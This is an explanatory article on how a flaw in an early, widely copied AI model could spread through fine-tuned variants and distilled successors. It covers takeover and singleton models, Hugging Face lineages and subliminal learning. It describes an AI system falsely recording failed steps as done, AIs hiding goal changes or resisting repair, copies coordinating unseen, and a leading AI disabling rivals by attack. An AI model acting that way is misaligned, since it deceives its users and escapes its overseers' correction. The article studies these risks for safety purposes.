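# The first widely used AI system and its copies: how an early design and its flaws could spread before anyone notices

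## The scenario, its origin and the argument in five premises

An early, widely used artificial intelligence (AI) system may pass its flaws on to many later systems, since developers commonly build new systems out of existing ones. This possibility is a topic in AI safety, which studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The scenario combines an idea from the 1960s, that the first machine able to design other machines would shape everything after it, with the later idea that an AI can harm people even though nobody meant it to.

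In the scenario, a company releases a general-purpose AI system, and within two years hospitals, banks, schools and thousands of smaller firms depend on it. Training a comparable system from scratch would cost more than most of them can afford, so they adapt the existing one. One software firm alters it to finish long office jobs without stopping for approval. Customers like the altered system, and other firms build products on it. The alteration has a side effect that nobody tested for. When a step fails in a certain uncommon way, the system records it as done. Each customer sees a handful of odd cases a year and blames a clerk or a bad connection. By the time an engineer traces the cases to one cause, systems with the same fault are handling payrolls, insurance claims and hospital orders in forty countries.

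Nobody in the scenario acts in bad faith, and the system does not need a plan of its own. In more serious versions, the system is more capable than its users and the flaw is in its goals, so it may hide the flaw or resist repair.

### Models, weights and descendants

The system in the story is a *model*, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*, and only a little on instructions that a programmer wrote. A language model takes in text and uses its weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It produces a sentence or a computer command by repeating this step many times. The weights are stored in a file, so anyone who has the file can copy them exactly.

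Developers set the weights in two stages. In *pretraining*, they give the model a stretch of text, and it calculates probabilities for the next fragment. A procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has a broad command of language and facts but no consistent way of behaving. Developers give it one in *post-training*, where they train it further on sample answers, people's ratings of its answers or tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

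*Fine-tuning* is any training that starts from finished weights and uses a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A customer can fine-tune a model long after its maker has finished with it. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer needs only those outputs, not the teacher's weights.

A system's *design* is everything that determines how it behaves, including its architecture, training recipe, data, behavioural rules and weights. A *flaw* is a property of a design that causes harmful or unwanted behaviour in some circumstances, possibly rare ones.

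A *copy* runs the same weights as the original. A hospital that installs the company's file on its own computers has a copy, along with every flaw in those weights. A *variant* is a system made by altering the original's weights. The office system in the story is a variant, because the software firm fine-tuned the company's model; it keeps most of the original's abilities and may lose an old flaw or gain a new one. A *successor* is a later system built with the earlier one's recipe, data, outputs or help, even if its weights are entirely new. If a rival distils the office system into a cheaper model, that model is a successor, and it may learn to make false "done" entries if the outputs the rival collected contained them. A *lineage* is a system together with all the variants and successors that descend from it.

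### The five premises

With these terms the argument takes a short form.

1. The first AI system to come into wide use is, for some years, the most influential actor of its time.
2. Most later AI systems descend from it.
3. A small change of design can make a safe system unsafe.
4. Such a flaw stays unnoticed for longer than it takes to spread.
5. Many similar flawed systems do more harm than one, or harm that is harder to undo.

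The conclusion is that a flaw in the first design, or in a variant with many descendants, will probably reach a large share of AI systems before anyone finds it, and will do more damage than a flaw in a single system could.

The argument needs both premise 2 and premise 4. Without common descent, a flaw would stay in the product where it arose. If engineers found flaws faster than developers passed them on, they could withdraw the bad version while it was still rare. Premise 2 must also hold for the variant where the flaw arose, because the flaw reaches only that variant's descendants. For the flaw to spread widely, either many developers must build on the office system or many firms must make the same alteration independently.

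Premise 3 explains how a flaw could arise if the original was sound, so the argument doesn't need it if the original was flawed from the start. Premise 5 doesn't affect whether the flaw spreads, but the last clause of the conclusion depends on it. Someone who rejects premise 5 can accept everything else and regard the problem as similar to a very large product recall.

Premise 1 strengthens the argument but is not essential to it. The argument would still work if the common ancestor were neither the first system nor the most influential actor, but a modest free model that everyone happened to build on in some later year. Premise 1 raises the stakes and gives a reason to expect premise 2, since people tend to build on what is already widely used.

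Premise 4 compares two durations, and the result is sensitive to both. The *detection lag* is the time between a flaw entering a design and someone identifying its cause. If the number of systems with the flaw doubles every *d* months and the lag is *L* months, one flawed system becomes 2^(*L*/*d*) by the time the cause is identified. With a doubling every two months, a lag of six months gives 8 systems, a year gives 64 and two years give 4,096. Growth slows as customers run out, so the formula fits only the early phase, but that is when a recall is still cheap.

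The argument also depends on several premises all being true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each premise has a probability of 80 per cent and they are independent, the probability is only 33 per cent for all five together and 41 per cent for the four without premise 1. The premises support one another to some degree (premise 1 makes premise 2 more likely), so the joint probability would be somewhat higher.

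Premise 2 applies equally to good and bad designs. Developers who copied a safe first system would spread its safety as widely as they would spread a flaw, and most of the hope in the early literature rested on this possibility.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would thus be "the last invention that man need ever make",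 provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A popular retelling in Gizmodo ends the quotation before that condition.

Good did not oppose building an ultraintelligent machine. In *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat quotes another line from the paper saying, in effect, that human survival depends on building one early.

In Good's passage, the first machine shapes later machines by designing them. This is a very strong form of premise 2, since every later machine of any consequence owes its design to the first. Much then depends on the condition about docility. If the first machine's advice about control were subtly wrong, its successors could come with the wrong controls, and by Good's definition no person would be clever enough to be sure of catching the mistake.

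The weak step is the explosion, which Good thought would "unquestionably" come. Suppose the first machine improves on human designs by 10 units of ability, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then levels off at 20 units. An explosion requires that gains do not shrink in this way, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine whether they would.

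### Creating Friendly AI

The terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a nearly book-length design for benevolent AI, published by the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Friendly AI" meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The term described outward behaviour, whatever mechanism produced it. To the objection that morality is relative, Yudkowsky replied that at least 95 per cent of people would dislike an AI that wiped out humanity, which gives designers one definite target.

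Yudkowsky uses "UnFriendly" both for an AI that was not designed on friendly principles and for one that started out friendly and broke. The glossary separates two kinds of breakage. A *failure of Friendliness* is a mistake that leads an otherwise friendly AI to act harmfully, and the AI or its programmers may be able to correct it. A *catastrophic* failure disables or bypasses the machinery for correcting mistakes, so the AI no longer aims to be friendly at all. Today's usual term, "misaligned", does not distinguish between the two.

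Yudkowsky's first AI is the first *self-modifying* AI to exceed human intelligence, not a popular product like the one in the scenario. It rewrites its own program and may go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or hours. It would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky therefore advised designers to plan as if they had to "get it right the first time", with no unrecoverable error in the first version. His argument supports premise 1 only for a system whose head start comes from self-improvement. A system with a billion users that could not improve itself would need some other source of dominance.

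Yudkowsky thought that no single commercial AI system was likely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001", but still urged companies to make their systems compatible with later, safer designs. Programmers can split a unified goal system, in which all goals derive from one source, into separate drives much more easily than they can unify separate drives. An early choice about structure, made when little depends on it, can therefore limit later versions.

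Yudkowsky was conditionally optimistic about premise 3. He argued that if someone replaced a self-improving AI's sorting routine with a slower one, the AI would notice and switch it back. An AI that truly wanted to be friendly should repair errors in its friendliness in the same way, and should stay friendly through random hardware errors and half-finished changes to its code. Yudkowsky proposed this as a standard for designers to meet, and on this view a friendliness that a small change could destroy was badly built from the start.

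The passage closest to the modern scenario concerns copies that change. Yudkowsky disliked breeding AIs by trial and selection, but worked through a case in which others tried it. A friendly AI gains access to a new machine with a thousand processors. It fills the machine with a hundred copies of itself, on ten processors each, then picks the twelve that perform best and combines them into the next generation, with some random changes. To keep their descendants friendly, the AIs screen every change twice, first with a tenth of their computing capacity and then with all of it. The idea is that a thousand harmful changes would pass the first screen and fail the second before one passed both. The exercise should therefore be abandoned the first time the second screen catches a harmful change that the first missed.

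Flaws could pile up in such a population only if each one passed the screening, went unnoticed by the AI that carried it and by the others, and helped its carrier reproduce. Yudkowsky called that outcome "unlikely verging on the absurd" and asked why the community would not simply keep versions of the original AI to spot any drift.

Taken by itself, the verdict contradicts premise 4, but it assumes conditions that present-day lineages do not meet. Yudkowsky's AIs understand their own source code and want to catch flaws. A firm that fine-tunes a language model changes weights that nobody can read like source code, and it does so for its own purposes. The original model has no control over the changes. Yudkowsky's optimism in 2001 also did not extend to breeding in general, since he could think of no way to make undirected evolution of AIs acceptably safe. The suggestion about keeping the original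 still applies, because a developer can store an unaltered copy and compare its answers with a variant's.

Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky takes the possibility of a hidden, inherited flaw more seriously. An AI whose goals had gone wrong might conceal the change once and look normal from then on. He proposed a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof log of every input and every change to the code, from which investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and search it again with better tools. The log would have to begin with the first AI that passed any content on to later AIs, "especially concepts, memories, neural networks" and other material that people cannot read. Investigators could not fully trust any analysis tool that the AI might have touched. These precautions make sense only if flaws can pass from one AI to its successors and stay undiscovered for a long time. A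 full check would take as much computing as the AI had used in its whole existence. Yudkowsky expected that only very well-funded projects could afford a recorder and that the rest would rely on regular snapshots.

Yudkowsky did not rely on having many separate AIs for safety either. One unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage, so designers should not count on the majority to restrain it. And if one project after another produces a superintelligence, an aggressor will eventually appear, just as someone who keeps turning over cards will eventually reach the ace of spades. If people build a hundred AIs independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If the hundred are copies of a single design, the chance stays at 1 per cent, but if one is an aggressor, all of them are.

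## Whether the first widely used AI would be the most influential actor

Premise 1 is that the first widely used AI would be "the most influential actor of its time", and both *influential* and *actor* have several meanings. In general, a system influences an outcome if the outcome would have been different if the system had behaved differently. If a customer would have got the same advice from any of ten rival products, the one that gave it had no influence by this test.

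### Reach, power and influence on later systems

*Reach* is the number of people and decisions a system affects. *Power* is what it can bring about when others resist. *Influence on later systems* is how much the behaviour of those systems depends on its design. A system can have one of these without the others. A spelling checker affects billions of sentences but can't stop anyone from switching it off. A secret program that can shut down power stations has power and almost no reach. A free model that students and small firms like to build on may have few direct users but thousands of later models derived from it.

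The actor could be a single running instance, which answers one customer's question and then ends. It could also be the model (one set of weights and all its copies), the model's whole lineage, or the company that trains the model, sets its price and can withdraw it. These are not always easy to tell apart. The researcher Kaj Sotala writes in *AI risk model* (2016) that if several AIs share goals and pass all their information to one another, it's largely a matter of taste whether to count them as several AIs or as one with many parts.

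An AI model's reach is usually best measured across all its copies together. Suppose people make a billion decisions a year with advice from one model, and a bias in its weights changes 1 per cent of them in the same direction, for example towards refusing a loan. The model has then changed 10 million decisions, even though no copy changed more than a few and the copies never communicated.

Now suppose a thousand unlike advisers share the work. Each advises on a million decisions and tips 10,000 of them, but whether it leans towards refusing or granting is a matter of chance. Together they still tip 10 million decisions. Most of the effects cancel, however, and the typical surplus on one side is 10,000 × √1,000, or about 316,000. That is about 3 per cent of the single model's effect. (Cancelling protects only the total. Someone who wrongly loses a loan gains nothing from a stranger who wrongly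 gets one.)

A model can have this effect without the whole market. If it advises on 80 per cent of the decisions, it tips 8 million of them, and the other advisers could offset only 2 million even if they all leaned the other way.

### When a lead turns into control

The early literature was mostly about power. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described a possible *first-mover effect*, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches some key threshold of intelligence. This assumes that the first AI past the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can stop any later AI from doing so if it is friendly.

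Several thresholds could give the first AI to cross them a decisive lead. In one scenario, the leader begins the rapid self-improvement described in Yudkowsky's 2001 book before any rival does. In another, two AIs are almost level, but one gains control of very fast manufacturing a few hours before the other, and that head start is enough for it to prevail. Yudkowsky's precedent was the human species, which crossed the thresholds for speech, technology and abstract thought a little earlier than its close relatives, the chimpanzees, and ended up with all the technology.

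Yudkowsky presented his belief in sharp jumps in intelligence as an opinion, not a calculated result, and wanted a strategy that would still work if no jump came.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An AI or a world government could be a singleton. It need not manage everyday life, as long as it can prevent threats to its own position and control the most important features of its world.

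The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use three lengths of time to work out whether a leading AI would become a singleton. The leader needs an attack time *A* to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables any undefended rival. The runner-up starts after a lag *L* and needs a defence time *D* to protect itself. The leader ends up alone if *A* < *L* + *D*. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, that outcome is nearly certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, its probability is about 0.3 per cent.

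The model assumes that the leader seeks power and that both AIs take the same time to become dangerous, so the speed of their rise cancels out. Its result depends heavily on attack time, which nobody has measured. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that in computer security, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but the balance may shift towards defenders as investment grows.

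Self-improvement can turn a small lead into a large one, but only if it is fast relative to the length of the lead. Suppose a rival is three months behind and both systems improve at the same rate. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is thirteen doublings ahead, or about 8,000 times as capable.

### Increasing returns to adoption

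A system could also come to dominate without attacking anyone, if each new user made it more attractive to the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

The first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), contains the basic model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of buyers, who arrive one at a time in random order and keep whatever they choose. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more buyers choose it.

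Suppose some buyers prefer technology A, getting a benefit of 10 from A and 5 from B, while the others get the reverse, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 to its benefit. At first, everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. Eventually one technology gets three buyers ahead. If it is A, its extra users add 6 to its benefit, which outweighs the 5 points by which the next buyer with a taste for B prefers B. That buyer chooses A, which widens A's lead, so every later buyer chooses A too.

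Each technology has an even chance of winning, and on average the first nine buyers determine which one wins. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences, but not the order in which they arrived, could predict that one technology would take the whole market but not which one.

A head start improves the odds considerably. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the analysis to markets where one technology starts ahead. In the example, if A has *h* users (up to three) before B goes on sale, A's chance of winning is (3 + *h*)/6. One early user raises that chance from 50 to 67 per cent, two raise it to 83 per cent and three raise it to 100 per cent.

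The technology that wins may be the worse one. Suppose technologies A and B compete for identical buyers. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each purchase, while B is worth 8 and would gain 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more valuable to the next buyer, so everyone else chooses it too. After ten purchases A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if those buyers had chosen it instead.

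Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard. Early typewriters had various layouts, most often alphabetical. In 1873 Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters to stop the type bars from jamming, and the Remington factory mass-produced his machine. Employers bought it, typists learned it and other manufacturers copied it. Economists dispute how much better the later alternatives are. QWERTY won out over the earlier layouts because it was on the machine that a large factory produced.

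The results of Arthur's model depend on its assumptions. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, for instance by driving up the price of a scarce input, the market settles at an even split between the two technologies. If the benefits of popularity level off, both can survive. AI services fit the model only partly. More users bring a developer more revenue and attract more compatible software, but they also compete for a limited supply of computer chips. Unlike Arthur's buyers, a customer can subscribe to two assistants or change supplier the next month.

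### Hanson's objection and the effect of cheap copying

Economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the first-mover effect in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Hanson accepted that machines could one day surpass people, but he doubted that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world in the process.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so well that it expects to take over much of the world economy. He thought investors should be sceptical, since no company produces more than a small part of what it uses, and other companies would keep improving too. The closest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools for building better tools. Many of its ideas spread, but the laboratory didn't take over anything. Hanson also argued that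 first movers had gained less from each great economic change than from the one before, because knowledge leaked out faster. Britain, for example, industrialised first, but other countries soon followed.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI project might not need to trade. An improvement to one AI's internal workings might be useless to an AI built differently, even if it leaked. He also thought that a few deep insights could matter more than many small ones, as a modest change in primate brains apparently did.

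A related objection is that if AI improves gradually, there will be many slightly weaker systems when the best one appears, and together they may outweigh it. Suppose the best system costs 1 billion dollars a year to run, fifty slightly weaker ones cost 100 million each, and 100,000 small ones cost 20,000 each. The best system then accounts for an eighth of the 8 billion dollar total.

This objection is weaker if most of a system's cost is in developing it and running another copy is cheap. The developer can then sell the best system to everyone, and customers have little reason to use the second best. The copies could also gain power by acting together. If they had the same harmful goal, each could predict what the others would do, so they might coordinate without exchanging messages.

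Language models are cheap to copy, but running them still costs money, so price matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a standard index and cost 60 per cent as much. Many customers will accept a slightly weaker model at that price for routine work. Cheap copying therefore favours a few widely copied models, not necessarily just one.

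### What happened to earlier pioneers

Business research has examined whether the first product in a market keeps its lead. Studies from the 1980s found that pioneers had market shares of around 30 per cent. Many of these studies used a database of surviving businesses in which 52 per cent of firms described themselves as pioneers.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied 36 product categories using books and magazines written while each market was developing. They identified each category's *market pioneer*, the first firm to sell the product, and its *early leader*, the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly. They counted a firm as failed if it had stopped selling the product under its original brand.

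| | Failed | Average share | Still the market leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market pioneers, all 36 categories | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders, all 36 categories | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Market pioneers, 16 categories begun after the Second World War | 44% | 7% | 6% |
| Early leaders, the same 16 categories | 6% | 20% | 44% |

Early leaders entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In the post-war categories, the average gap was five years, and the typical pioneer led for only five years. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975. IBM entered in 1981 and was the market leader when Golder and Tellis did their research. Remington-Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951, and IBM followed in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

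The results depend on how researchers define a market. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, although it pioneered plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that if researchers can define markets as narrowly as they like, every leader is the pioneer of some market, and no evidence could count against pioneer advantage. Lieberman and Montgomery report mixed findings on survival, but agree that pioneers often gain a larger share for a time. In money market funds, for example, the first entrant had an average share of 29 per cent, the second 19 per cent and the third 6 per cent.

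They also say that later entrants easily overtake a pioneer when products improve quickly and customers broadly agree on which product is better. Language models are improving quickly, and customers largely agree on which is better for tasks with checkable results. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* similarly reports that pioneers do worse where customers value quality more than variety, and that they have lower market shares and fail more often where later entrants benefit from much better technology.

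Premise 1 is about the first *widely used* AI, which is more like an early leader than a pioneer. The high failure rate of pioneers is therefore weak evidence against it. The figures for early leaders are more relevant, and they show about an even chance of still leading decades later. This may be too optimistic for AI, because Golder and Tellis chose twelve of the categories from a list of brands that had led their markets in 1923. More importantly, they followed brands, and a brand can last through many designs. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since its launch in 2022. The brand may lead for years even if no single set of weights is used for nearly that long.

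### Reach and capability in late 2026

ChatGPT has the greatest reach of any AI assistant, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. The firm Graphite estimated that people opened six leading chatbots 76 billion times in September 2026, and that 61.35 billion of these sessions, about 81 per cent, were on ChatGPT (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). In August, ChatGPT sent 95 per cent of the visits that websites received from AI assistants, and Google's Gemini sent less than 3 per cent, according to Loupia (*ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, 2026).

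Yet Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, had reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority as more consumers chose Gemini. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users at the time, and by September Google also claimed a billion for the Gemini app. Counting users gives someone who opens an assistant once a month the same weight as someone who opens it every hour. Session counts better indicate how many decisions an assistant might affect, but they leave out automated use, in which a company's software sends requests directly to a model.

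With 81 per cent of sessions, ChatGPT comes close to the dominant adviser in the thought experiment, if the same model answers most of its users. It has more reach than any other assistant, but not necessarily more than every other kind of actor. Southern (2026) notes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that AI assistants still send only a small share of the visitors that websites receive. The Graphite report covered in the article no longer compares AI with search engines, because Graphite could not do so reliably.

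The most used assistant doesn't have the most capable public model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, led with a score of 368. Raschka also measured the lag of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

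Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in computer security. The longer lag in computer security matters because breaking into rivals' computers is one of the likelier ways for an AI to turn a lead into power.

Lags of this size support Hanson's view that knowledge leaks quickly, but they don't rule out a singleton. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader three months ahead would still win if it could disable its rivals within a month. The best public model's lead over rival closed models is at most as long as its lead over open ones, and probably shorter. But developers may have stronger models they have not released, as Raschka notes, so the true lead could be longer than public comparisons show.

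Raschka's dates also show how briefly each model leads. Claude Fable 5 set a record among public models in June, Claude Fable 5.1 set another around the beginning of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in December. If the "actor" in premise 1 is a single set of weights, it doesn't remain the most capable for "some years", though a company or a lineage of models might.

### Being first or being the most copied

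The evidence supports premise 1 if influence means reach and the actor is a company or its product. ChatGPT has had by far the most use of any assistant, and early leaders often keep their position for a long time. The evidence doesn't support the premise if influence means power, because ChatGPT's users can leave, OpenAI can withdraw any model behind it, and several rivals have systems of similar ability. Power could still become concentrated if self-improvement became very fast or attacks became much quicker than defences, but that would favour the first system to cross the relevant threshold, which might not be the first widely used one.

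A model's influence on later systems depends on how much access developers have to it. Only the developer of a closed model can freely fine-tune its weights, although outsiders may be able to train on its outputs. Anyone with enough hardware can alter an open-weight model, even an obscure one. A flaw in a popular open model could therefore end up in more systems built by others than a flaw in the most popular assistant, even though the assistant's flaw could reach more people in the short term.

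An early start helps a model gain descendants, since developers write tools and instructions for whatever model is available. But a later model can catch up quickly if developers prefer it. Suppose one open model gains 100 variants a month and a rival appears a year later, when the first has 1,200. If the rival gains 500 a month, both will have 1,500 after three months. The first model keeps its influence only if the later one inherited part of its design.

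## How a design and its traits pass to later systems

A developer who builds on an earlier model may reuse its weights, its outputs, its training recipe or only its written rules. Each carries a different part of the design, so a flaw that passes easily through one may not pass through another.

### Altered weights

Fine-tuning usually changes the original model's weights only slightly, so most of its properties, good or bad, survive unless the new training examples relate to them. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) argues that a fine-tuned model keeps its ancestor's vocabulary, knowledge, cultural assumptions, memorised text and licence terms, because fine-tuning mostly changes style and format.

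Câmara founded a company that develops its own language models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about vocabulary is easy to check. Every language model cuts text into fragments, called *tokens*, from a fixed list. Câmara split the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights using seven such lists and found that Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, took up to ten times as many tokens as English. More tokens mean more computing and, on commercial services, a higher bill. If an Ethiopian firm fine-tunes a model that has one of these lists, Amharic still takes just as many tokens, because a new list would mean retraining the part of the model that takes in text.

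Many developers leave the original weights unchanged. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, the developer freezes the weights and trains an *adapter*, a small set of numbers that is added to them. The adapter's *rank* limits how many independent changes it can make to the model's calculations. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for that table has 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Other developers *quantise* a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on a smaller computer, or *merge* two models by combining their weights, so that the new model descends from both.

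A developer who knows about an inherited flaw can train against it. Otherwise, the only reliable way to avoid it is to start from different weights, and even then the new model may acquire the flaw in another way.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced which models were made from which others among the 1.86 million then on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Each model on the site has *metadata*, a short structured description of details such as its licence, languages and task. If a developer made the model from another one, the metadata may include a tag that names the parent model.

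Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link parent models to their children and build family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contained the original model and 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original, but only two of those had descendants of their own. A few trees ran to nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar models in a family were by comparing the terms in their metadata, with rare terms counting for more. Models in the same family had much more similar metadata than models picked at random. The researchers did not run the models or compare their weights, so these results concern what developers wrote about the models, not how the models behave.

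Two models fine-tuned from the same parent unexpectedly resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 10 of them at random, a child shares 90 traits with its parent but only about 81 with its sibling. Siblings end up more alike only if they change in similar ways. For example, if both children replace the same 10 traits with the same new ones, they share all 100 traits with each other but only 90 with the parent.

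The metadata showed developers changing models in several of these shared directions. They narrowed a model's listed languages, usually towards English, replaced restrictive licences with permissive ones and let software write the documentation. This matters for premise 2 because a flaw can also spread when many firms independently make the same change. Developers who serve the same market with the same tools seem to make similar changes, at least in the features they describe.

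A child's *model card*, the document that explains a model's uses and risks, was also on average about half as long as its parent's, so a warning on the original's card may never reach a grandchild's users. Licences changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded inheritances, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. Licence terms can help people trace a model's ancestry. Câmara notes, for example, that Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to begin its name with "Llama".

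The family trees are incomplete because they include only the links that developers recorded. They also show different sizes of the same product as unrelated if each has its own base model, even when one company built them all with the same recipe.

### How concentrated descent was in 2026

Hugging Face took more than 1,000 days to accumulate its first million models and 335 days to add the second million, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). Hugging Face's *Models* page now lists 3,192,960.

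Most of these models have hardly any users. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. In the company's summer report, 1.5 per cent of models accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

These figures overstate the concentration among general assistants, since many of the downloads are of small models. The most downloaded model in the 2025 study was a filter for explicit images. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights made up 83 per cent of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion made up 1 per cent.

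The largest family descends from Qwen, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research cites Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

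Even that is less than 6 per cent of the models on the site, so no family comes close to being the ancestor of most of them. Qwen also comes in many versions and sizes, each with its own weights. A flaw in the weights of one does not reach the variants of another unless the two share the training data or recipe that caused it.

Premise 2 fits the largest open models better. In the first seven months of 2026, most open models with over 100 billion weights released in the United States were fine-tuned, quantised or converted versions of Chinese ones, 华尔街见闻 reports. Many were converted to run on particular computer chips and should behave almost exactly like the originals. But the Chinese originals came from several competing companies, so these models have a few common ancestors rather than a single one.

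Premise 4 compares the pace of descent with the detection lag. Developers published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in those seven months, so the total grew steadily rather than doubling repeatedly. At 195 a day, they would add about 71,000 in a year, or 47 per cent of the summer total. If a flaw spread at that pace, the problem would grow to about 1.5 times its original size during a one-year detection lag, compared with 64 times in the earlier doubling example.

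Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest family trees of models grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a younger family may be spreading faster than Qwen. A count of published variants also doesn't show how many people run each one.

### Traits hidden in a teacher's outputs

A careful rival that distils the office system from the opening scenario can search the collected outputs for false "done" entries and delete them. This precaution can fail because of *subliminal learning*, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025.

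Cloud and colleagues did much of their work on OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the four-step experiment on open-weight models.

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal or person and to let this influence its answers.
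2. They give the teacher sequences of numbers to continue and collect 30,000 answers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tune a student on these numbers. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never receives the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal or person. For comparison, they ask a control student, which trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

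The effect can be very large. With Qwen2.5-7B, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a control student.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a teacher model's number sequences from ordinary ones. The classifier could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

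Results for other traits and models were uneven. Qwen students trained on numbers generated by elephant, dog or tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Training on chess opening moves also passed on traits, but more weakly than training on numbers.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that subliminal learning generally requires the student and teacher to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model.

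A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why a shared starting point matters. Its answers about numbers depend on *a* + *b*, while its tendency to mention cats depends on *b* alone. Both weights start at 0. The teacher has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its number output is 1. The student trains until its number output is also 1. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student then has half of the teacher's tendency to mention cats, although it trained only on numbers. In a model from another family, the weights behind number answers might not affect mentions of cats, in which case the same training would leave that tendency unchanged.

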